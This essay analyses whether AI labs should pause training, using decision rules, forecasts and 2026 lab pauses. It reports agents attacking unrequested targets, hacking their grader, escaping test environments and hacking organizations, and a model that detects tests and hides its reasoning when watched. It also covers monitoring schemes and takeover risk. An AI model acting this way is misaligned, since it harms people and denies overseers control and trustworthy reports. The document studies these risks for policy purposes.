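The next model will always be a better research subject, so waiting for a better one could go on forever. Anyone who wants to stop eventually needs a reason to stop at a particular point, and Amodei gives two. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. His second reason is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which alarmed him. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success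 of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it added even one or two years before models reach critical levels and companies used that time to work on alignment.

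Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training but take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had. Anthropic has unilaterally committed to admitting such evaluators. The plan's other two steps, joint limits among companies in democracies and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depend on others' cooperation.

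His timing is convenient for Anthropic, which became a leading developer during the years when, by his account, slowing down made little sense. That is a reason to compare his argument with the views of people who have different interests. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, reached a similar conclusion about the present. In a June interview, he told Reed (2026) that governments should slow AI development now, or preferably should have done so already.

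Irving is less hopeful than Amodei about what experiments on existing models can show. All the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a "phase shift" once models are better than the people supervising them. He gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model that was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks when it answered factual questions. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Good behavior may likewise fail to carry over from human-level models to much more capable ones.

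If Irving is right, waiting for a slightly stronger model improves the evidence only up to the point where that evidence matters most. He therefore wants more theory, and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems that arise above human level. Theorists can also now use existing models to propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs. They lacked this help before 2020, so Belrose's historical comparison is a poor guide to what they could achieve during a pause today.

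### Leaving the safety work to AI

A very late stop is also attractive because AI itself could do much of the safety research. Developers would wait until their models could automate AI research, then use them to work on alignment and on defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons. A guest interviewed by Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast expects perhaps a year or less between that point and the arrival of uncontrollable superintelligence. The plan relies on an untrusted AI to make that same AI safe. It could also fail if companies break their promise to redirect their models to this work.

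The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favors a late stop, for a different reason. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive will die eventually, and superintelligence might extend their lives enormously. In the simplest form of the argument, people can expect m more years of life without superintelligence and M years if it goes well, and there is a probability P that it kills everyone. Developing it raises life expectancy if

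(1 − P) × M > m, or P < 1 − m/M

With 40 years for m and 1,400 for M, the limit is about 97%. Bostrom doesn't present that as an acceptable risk, because the simple model ignores who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth year is worth as much as the first. His fuller models include such factors, and he still often favors moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, highlights his phrase for this approach, "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

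In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and he warns in a forum version of the paper that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. If future generations count, extinction is far worse and delay does relatively little harm.

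Bostrom's pause also comes after the run, so it lacks the main advantage of stopping beforehand, which is that there is nothing to steal.

### Why stopping may get harder

In 2026, advocates of an early stop argued that a pause at human-level AI would be much harder to arrange than one now. By then a model could replace workers in many jobs, so stopping would mean giving up far more money, and industry lobbyists would resist it more strongly. A company's judgment would also suffer, because it would be weighing a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe and would have a strong incentive to believe that the catastrophe was unlikely. The advocates admit that a later pause could gain public support, since voters may demand one if AI starts taking large numbers of jobs.

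They also worry about secret research. Inspectors have some chance of noticing AI research while it takes a large team of experts, but very little once one person with a good model can do the same work in a garage. This argument is stronger for research on algorithms than for very large training runs, which need an enormous data center however few people work there. A late ban on very large runs might therefore still be enforceable when a ban on AI research no longer is.

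They object to the plan for AI labor described above because any model clever enough to speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, since progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US policy group, report an experiment that gives the plan's supporters some hope. Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety, with similar budgets of five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. But results on this problem could be scored, and nobody has shown that AI can do as well on safety questions where people can't agree on what counts as success.

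A late stop depends on people noticing the danger in time, and the tests for that are getting worse. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its reasoning, the model wrote down much less of it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company that plans to stop at the last moment is relying on the same kind of tests and on its own willingness to act when they are inconclusive.

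Stopping takes preparation too, because governments have to draft rules, negotiate with each other and find ways to check compliance. Advocates of an early stop think doing this once would make it easier to do again, and would show a skeptical public that a pause is possible. Their critics point to COVID-19, when many people who had accepted that emergency measures might be necessary turned against them after living through them. An early AI pause during which nothing alarming happened could similarly make the next one harder to get.

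The US government's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is some evidence that officials can move fast when they are frightened. But the order restricted the use of finished models without stopping anyone from training new ones, and officials didn't need to negotiate with China first.

### Agreeing on a condition in advance

Fist and Khan would base the timing on risk thresholds rather than a date. They want the government to identify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them through careful analysis. If AI research reaches a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move people and computing power from the risky work to spreading the benefits of existing AI and making further automation safer. Until then, it would prepare, for example by making companies disclose more about their automated research and by funding technology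 to verify an agreement.

A rule that applies only if AI automates its own development could appeal to people who disagree about whether or when that will happen. Those who think it never will happen lose little by accepting the rule, while those who expect it next year get a commitment before the pressure to continue becomes overwhelming. Fist and Khan also fear that politicians without a plan would react to a crisis with a crude measure such as a ban on data centers.

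A condition still has to trigger early enough to matter. METR's simple forecast, which Fist and Khan cite, is that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, so there might be years to prepare. But Amodei thinks the acceleration has already begun, and Fist and Khan ask how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential. A reader pointed out that their plan also aims to extend the US lead in AI, which could mean speeding up the same research that the thresholds are supposed to restrain.

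### A simple decision rule

Whatever the timing, the choice at a particular run comes down to four quantities. Let p be the chance that this run produces the model that causes a catastrophe, and r the share of that risk that a review would remove. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and c is the cost of the delay. If the company goes ahead immediately, the expected loss is p × L. If it holds the run for a review, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost c. Holding is better if

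p × r × L > c

If p is 2% and r is 25%, their product is 0.5%, or one in 200, so holding the run is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. The table gives the break-even figure for other values of p and r.

| Chance that the run is catastrophic | Review removes 5% of the risk | Review removes 25% | Review removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 times | 4,000 times | 2,000 times |
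| 2% | 1,000 times | 200 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 200 times | 40 times | 20 times |

At odds of 200 to 1, a delay that costs a company 600 million dollars would be worthwhile if it could prevent a loss of more than 120 billion. A global catastrophe would cost far more than that, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, and everyone else bears the rest. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore run risks that the public would refuse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to accept even more.

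The rule gives a much closer result when the harm from delay is also measured in lives. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, then at 200 to 1 a hold is worthwhile as long as it leads to fewer than 40 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year. On the extreme assumption that the new model would quickly end nearly all those deaths, an eight-month hold would lead to 40 million deaths, and any longer hold would do more harm than good. Bostrom's case for speed relies on assumptions of this kind. They are very generous, because the next run is unlikely to be all that humanity still needs to cure death. If a six-month hold led to only one in a hundred of the deaths that AI might prevent in that time, about 300,000 people would die because of it, and the case for holding would be strong again.

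### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the run as the last one, but what researchers learn during the hold can also make later runs safer. Suppose five more runs follow, each with a 2% risk, and the work done during the hold removes 5% of the risk from each. That adds another 0.5 percentage points to the benefit, and the break-even figure falls from 200 to 100. This favors stopping early, when more runs are still to come. However, if chips pile up during the pause and allow a bigger jump afterwards (a compute overhang), the next run may be riskier than it would have been without the pause.

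Rivals change the calculation too. Most of the benefit disappears if another company trains an equivalent model in the meantime without a review.

The largest disagreement is over p. In the discussion below her 2023 essay, Belrose put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2% for all runs combined. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the reinforcement learning from human feedback behind modern chatbots, is now much more worried. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, and in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) he estimates the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply that the risk grows, because it would have to average about 6% a year in the second and third years to reach 15%.

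Christiano sounded more alarmed in November. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto, he said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He thought there was meaningful risk even in the next 6 to 12 months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect roughly a 50% chance of takeover. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he said the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

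His numbers may have changed less than his tone, since 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio. But he did have new evidence. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told his audience AI had driven more progress in mathematics during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he had low confidence in. He has no quantitative model and says any number for the risk of takeover is a subjective opinion.

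Christiano's estimates cover the whole world for a year, while p in the rule is for a single run. Five companies that each train a frontier model once or twice a year do about eight runs a year. If a 10% risk were split equally among them, each run would carry about 1.3%, and a review that removed a quarter of that would break even at roughly 300 to 1. With his September figure of 4%, it would break even at about 800 to 1. The very largest run probably carries more than an equal share of the risk, so the 2% in the example is in line with his view. Someone who believes Belrose's old figure and spreads it over many years of runs would get a p far below 0.1%.

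### Stopping early in order to stop later

The rule also assumes that a company can stop whenever it decides to, and Christiano doubts that. A developer that built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons would have a good chance of losing the model or its methods to leaks or theft. Its risk assessments also might not reveal the problem in time. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to stop when it matters most.

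On that argument, an early stop's effect on the chance of a later one can matter more than its direct benefit. Suppose a run today has a 1% chance of catastrophe, a later run has a 10% chance, and a review removes a quarter of the risk in either case. Pausing today's run is then worth 0.25% of L, before subtracting any losses from delay. Pausing the later run would be worth 2.5% of L, but only if the pause happens. If practice now raises the chance of managing the later stop from 30% to 50%, that adds 0.5% of L, twice the direct benefit of stopping today. If the early stop instead provokes a backlash that lowers that chance from 30% to 20%, the loss cancels the direct benefit.

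Nobody has good evidence about which of these would happen. The odds are better if the early stop leaves something lasting, such as well-guarded model weights or inspectors who know how to check that a run has stopped. Planned Obsolescence made a similar point in 2023, arguing that a pause then would be useful mostly as a step towards recognizing the brink and stopping there for as long as necessary.

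## How much time does stopping one run buy?

If a developer delays one pretraining run by six weeks but continues the rest of its research, dangerous capabilities probably arrive only a few days later. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a delay like Anthropic's is 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because pretraining is only one of the ways a company improves its models.

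### What continues while the run waits

Researchers keep finding better algorithms while a large run is stopped, because they can test many ideas on small and medium runs. If better algorithms make the same compute three times as effective each year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 13% more out of the same chips, which offsets part of the delay.

The company can also use the chips it reserved for the run to train its existing models further. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training a model to reason often improves it more than other post-training does with the same compute. For example, o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation.

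The company can also use the spare chips to run its finished models for longer on each problem, with more attempts and more copies working together.

Existing models also do a growing share of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, each improvement could help produce the next quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Progress could then speed up without new chips. Stopping a run delays a model that would be better at research, but the company can keep using its current models to do research.

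### How six weeks turn into a few days

The AI Futures Project estimates delays with a model of AI progress in which a company's ability depends on its effective compute:

effective compute = training compute spent so far × software efficiency

Software efficiency is how much ability AI systems get from each computing operation. It rises with research effort, which comes from people, AI systems and the chips that run experiments, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. More capable AI does more research, which raises efficiency and makes AI more capable still.

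A rough calculation with this formula shows why a short hold has so little effect. Suppose that the training compute spent so far grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows tenfold, so effective compute grows fortyfold. If the company stops all training for six weeks, it ends up with about 15% less training compute than it would have had. It is then behind by

ln(1/0.85) ÷ ln(40) ≈ 0.044 years

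or about 16 days. Suppose it then resumes training at the rate it would have reached anyway. A year later, the total has quadrupled, the missing part is less than 4% of it, and the company is less than four days behind. If half of its training was reinforcement learning that never stopped, it is about two days behind. The full model has many more parts, so the close match with 2 to 3 days is partly luck, but the delay shrinks for the same reason.

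*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the multiplication in this formula because it applies the latest software to all the compute a company has ever spent, including runs that finished years ago and can't benefit from it. The post instead counts each operation at the efficiency of the software in use at the time. By that method, a company that stopped all training would be a full six weeks behind on the day it resumed, though it would then catch up faster. The formula may therefore understate the delay to a capability that is only a few months away.

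These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland and his colleagues now expect AI research to become fully automated in 2027, by which they mean that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. They revised their forecast because of METR's findings about Anthropic, and published it quickly with a warning that it might contain modeling errors. But the main conclusion about a six-week hold doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because even a delay five times as long as estimated would be about two weeks.

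### Waiting periods

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

The company keeps doing research during a waiting period, but with an older model. The faster models improve, the more this slows its research. Suppose a company needs four months to develop its next generation of models, each generation doubles the speed of research, and the company has to wait two months before using a new generation for research. The table shows the month in which it finishes each generation.

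| Generation | Without a wait | With a two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.75 | 11 | 3.25 |

The second generation arrives a month late because the company spent two months working at the old speed. It is therefore available for research later too, and the delays add up until they exceed the waiting period.

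The AI Futures Project's estimates follow the same pattern. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland therefore considers the 14-day rule more useful than the six-week hold, as long as it stays in force.

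Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results aren't independent confirmation. They point out that Amodei has argued for an extra year or two, but that his waiting period would provide about four months.

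Lifland's figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release ten minor updates, none significant by itself, and use each one for research immediately. The rule would need to compare each new model with the one the company was using 60 days earlier, so that small improvements add up.

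### Compute overhang

Some critics think a pause could make things worse by replacing a series of small jumps in capabilities with one big jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains the worry with a six-month pause. Chips keep getting faster and cheaper while nobody trains larger models, and when the pause ends, companies rush to use six months of hardware improvements at once.

Suppose a company doubles the compute of its largest run every six months, but pauses for a year after month 0. The table shows the size of its largest completed run as a multiple of the run at month 0.

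| Month | No pause | Pause, then full catch-up | Pause, then no catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

With full catch-up, the company goes straight from 1 to 4, and its safety researchers never get to study a model of size 2. If better algorithms also triple the value of compute during the year, effective compute jumps twelvefold. Without any catch-up, the company avoids this jump, and every later model arrives a year late.

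Reality probably lies somewhere in between. If the company recovers a share c of the progress it missed during a pause of P months, then

delay to later milestones = (1 − c) × P months

jump when the pause ends = c × P months of progress

A pause gains less time the more dangerous the jump is. If progress fully catches up afterward, the pause delays only the capabilities that would have arrived while it lasted.

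Nora Belrose, whose 2023 essay argued that safety researchers need strong models, also argued that a pause would make a sudden takeoff more likely. In a takeoff, AI rapidly becomes much more capable, partly by improving itself. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden takeoffs. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to check and align slightly stronger ones, but after a big jump the new model may be far more capable than any model they trust.

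Belrose expected a pause to exempt chip development, because graphics chips have so many other uses that a ban would be politically difficult. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every 2.5 years, a rate that gives 16-fold growth in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Better chips would also strengthen existing models during the pause by making it cheaper for them to think longer and check their work. She thought lifting the restrictions gradually would only partly help, because the compute that companies could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause, and governments would probably botch the schedule.

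AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies that a jump happens only if the restrictions end suddenly and developers are able to catch up. A government can avoid a sudden end by raising the limit in steps. Catching up is also harder than the table suggests, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also brings revenue, investment, talent and useful data, and a company that had paused would have less of each. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the missed progress a company would recover.

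Another reply is to stop making the chips. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run approved ones. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* explains that the older training chips would gradually go out of use, so nobody could use them to restart the race. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes a pause of about ten years. This answers Belrose's point about hardware, but it requires control of the world's chip supply, much more than a company needs to hold one run.

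Belrose's argument is strongest against a ban that lasts for years while chip production continues. The AI Futures Project, which supports slowing down, has a similar worry about international agreements and calls the unused chips "dry tinder". Belrose's argument has little force against a six-week hold. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, so even full catch-up would produce a smaller jump than the usual step between model generations.

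### Limiting the computing for research

Pausing one run affects only the final training, which uses a minority of research compute. A broader limit would cover all the compute a company uses to improve its models, including compute for experiments and AI researchers. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that progress that would take one year with a fixed amount of compute would take about six years with a tenth of that amount (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 years).

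The slowdown isn't the full tenfold because research doesn't respond one-for-one to compute. Let λ measure how strongly research effort depends on computing power, so that a tenfold cut reduces effort by a factor of 10^λ. Let β measure how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The post's argument leads to

slowdown = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

If improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and the slowdown comes only from lost research effort and equals 10^λ. If they get harder very quickly, better software can't make up for missing compute, and the slowdown approaches 10. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the slowdown is 6.

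*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) concludes that if experiments drive algorithmic progress and research compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that models can complete also grows half as fast. But that result assumes that AI research won't speed itself up through software alone, and Eth and Davidson think it could.

Some historical evidence suggests that caps would do less. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute was needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow such innovation much. But among the innovations that took significant resources, the requirements had doubled every year, so a fixed cap would affect more of them over time. His finding is also compatible with a large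 slowdown from a tenfold cut to a company's total compute, because that would force researchers to choose between projects, while a limit on the size of each project would still let them run thousands of small ones.

To impose such a cut, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that safety research would also produce capability gains worth about another 5%.

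Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects are both. The group would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety share of their compute, with limited exceptions. If a company used that compute to build a stronger model, its competitors could copy the research. But if the rules required too much openness, researchers might avoid testing ideas on the company's real models and methods for fear of leaks. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

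Companies could also get around the customer share by generating training data in advance, or by selling computing to another firm and buying the resulting data back. The AI Futures Project would ban them from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. Even then, engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply, so some progress would continue.

Minimum shares slow progress most at lower levels of capability, while a long lag on the models used for research slows it most at higher levels. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of nine months, much longer than Amodei's waiting period. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that full pauses don't give people the most time in the critical range of capabilities. He prefers limits on research compute that can change with conditions, along with a tax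 on deploying highly capable models. A developer that holds a run can't choose where in that range the few days it gains will fall.

### Pausing with and without safety research

A delay makes AI safer only if people use it to learn something or protect themselves. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how much the learning matters. Gan measures capability with an index, F, which runs from 0 when AI fully automates software engineering to 1 when it outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. Using figures from the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humanity irreversibly loses control of AI along the way.

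A company divides its compute, K, among customers, safety research and capability research. If capability research gets a share x, the index rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

Because of the square root, a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. φ(F), the contribution of AI researchers, grows tenfold over the takeoff and the company's compute grows eightfold, so research ends up about 28 times faster than it began (10 × √8). Progress is slow for a year, then so fast that the company covers the upper half of the index in the last three months.

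Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, meaning the chance per month that catastrophe happens now if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model with capability F in the world, and it accumulates for as long as the model is there. The term with k(F) is the danger of advancing to a stronger model that nobody understands yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both dangers.

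A pause stops the danger of advancing, but the existing models remain. During a pause, knowledge grows by m a month. If the company then follows its original path, a pause of P months changes the total hazard from H to

w × (1 − e^(−mP))/m + e^(−mP) × H

where w is the hazard of keeping the current model when the pause begins. The first part is the danger added while waiting, and the second is the later danger that remains after the extra learning. A total hazard of H means a 1 − e^(−H) chance of catastrophe, so Gan's 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. At the start of the takeoff, w is only 0.00235.

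The table applies this formula to a 12-month pause at the start. In Gan's main scenario, safety research gets 5% of compute at full speed and removes 8.3% of the later hazard every month. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by watching the models its customers use.

| What happens during the pause | Later hazard removed each month | Chance of catastrophe |
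|---|---|---|
| There is no pause | – | 75% |
| Nobody learns anything | 0% | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 4% | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 8% | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the capability researchers' compute | 17% | 15% |
| Safety research gets all compute | 21% | 9% |

A pause without learning is slightly worse than no pause. The other rows show an improvement, but its size depends on guesswork. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, which guessed that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to that level. Gan treated the regime as a one-year pause and worked backwards from the 40% to find how productive safety research would have to be. Nobody has measured that productivity. He also notes that in surveys, AI researchers give much lower estimates of the overall danger, with medians of 5–10%.

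The same formula gives a rough value for holding one run. If a six-week hold delays everything by 2.5 days and safety research continues at its usual level, the 75% risk falls by about a quarter of a percentage point. By the earlier decision rule, the hold is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than about 400 times as bad as the delay. If the company instead stopped all capability research for six weeks and gave the compute to safety, the risk would fall by about 9 points. Nearly all the difference comes from stopping the other research.

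#### Overhang in Gan's model

Gan finds that the growth of compute during a pause can reduce the danger. If nobody learns anything during the pause but the company resumes with all the chips it has accumulated, it moves through the dangerous levels faster, so each dangerous model is around for less time before the takeoff ends. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it, because the company would already have a dangerous model while it waits.

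This result depends on Gan's assumption that one large jump is no more dangerous than several small steps that add up to the same gain. Belrose would reject that assumption because she thinks large jumps are what make AI dangerous. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed.

The company could also use the extra chips for safety research. After a year's pause it has four times as much compute, so following its original path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety. In the main scenario this reduces the risk to only 2%, but customers get no service until the takeoff ends at month 30. Gan estimates that they lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

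#### Pauses, minimum shares and lags

Gan tests the AI Futures Project's proposals in ten versions of his model, which make different assumptions about safety research. A pause with safety research lowers the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points, and minimum shares lower it by 15 to 71 points. A long lag on the models used for research lowers the risk by as much as 36 points in some versions and raises it by as much as 12 in others. The lag can raise the risk because most of the extra time comes late, when the models in use are already very dangerous.

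The AI Futures Project favors slowing down late for the opposite reason. It expects more capable AI to help greatly with alignment and governance, which would make late months the most valuable. In Gan's model, if better AI triples the productivity of safety research over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge loses its value in that time, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to about month 9. Pausing then instead of immediately reduces the risk only slightly, from 30% to 27%.

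A few weeks are not enough in any of these cases. Gan also considers a cap on the monthly hazard, close to one that the AI Futures Project suggested. If researchers had no safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the cap, so they would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of the company's compute, so six weeks would get them about halfway through the first one.

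## What happened when companies held runs back?

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training in two separate episodes in 2026. The shortest hold with known dates lasted 11 days. The longest is still under way and will end in January at the earliest.

| Company | What it held back | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (RL) on the models it meant to release next | July | Two weeks later |
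| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Before August 18 | August 28 |
| Anthropic | RL on unreleased models | After two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks later |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | About September 20 | October 1 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November | January or later |

### OpenAI in July and August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer.

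OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August 18, attributes the slowdown to the break-in and to early evidence that the company's model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The break-in must have prompted the two-week pause, which began in July, because OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until August 7. Astra's test result probably mattered more for the largest run, which was meant to produce future versions of the model.

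That run restarted on August 28. The hold lasted about five and a half weeks if it began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21, or three weeks if it began with the finding about Astra.

Engineers spent the time separating risky work from the internet and other internal systems, and extending the monitoring. OpenAI had monitored the training runs it considered most dangerous, but not all runs in which models used tools. In the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious security boundary and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the run.

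Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and moved safety work into the new environments first. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The count doesn't show how large or useful the experiments were, but it suggests that research had not stopped.

OpenAI restarted the largest run once its new safety and security requirements were in place. It had also said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding, and it published such evidence four days after the restart. Its researchers gave models very hard hacking exercises and left them a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Outside testers found that Astra could tell about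 half the time that it was being tested, which makes the result less reassuring.

In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had restarted a large run for Astra's successors a few days before telling the public how dangerous the current version was.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers. If a run uses 10,000 chips to generate a model's attempts at tasks, OpenAI needs roughly 2,000 more to check them. After ten weeks, the monitoring has used as much computing as two weeks of the original work, so the permanent safeguards may well cost more than the pause did.

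### Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning

At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. The company was responding to two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. KTVU reports that Anthropic also reviewed 141,000 test runs in July and found that Claude had hacked three organizations.

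Anthropic blamed a pattern it called "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 first assumed it was in a simulation and kept that view even after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. The company also blamed its RL training environments. A model that learns there to finish the task by any means can carry the habit into other work, so pausing RL made more sense than pausing pretraining would have.

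During the pause, Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic mentioned moving about 150 product engineers to security work too, but that began in April, three months before the incidents, so it wasn't a result of the pause. When Anthropic announced these measures, an outside review by METR was still to come, and the company itself judged whether its fixes were sufficient.

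Anthropic didn't say how much the pause cost, but it warned investors in its October stock market filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing also described four models that had escaped their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier RL environments. This may be the same pause or a later, narrower one.

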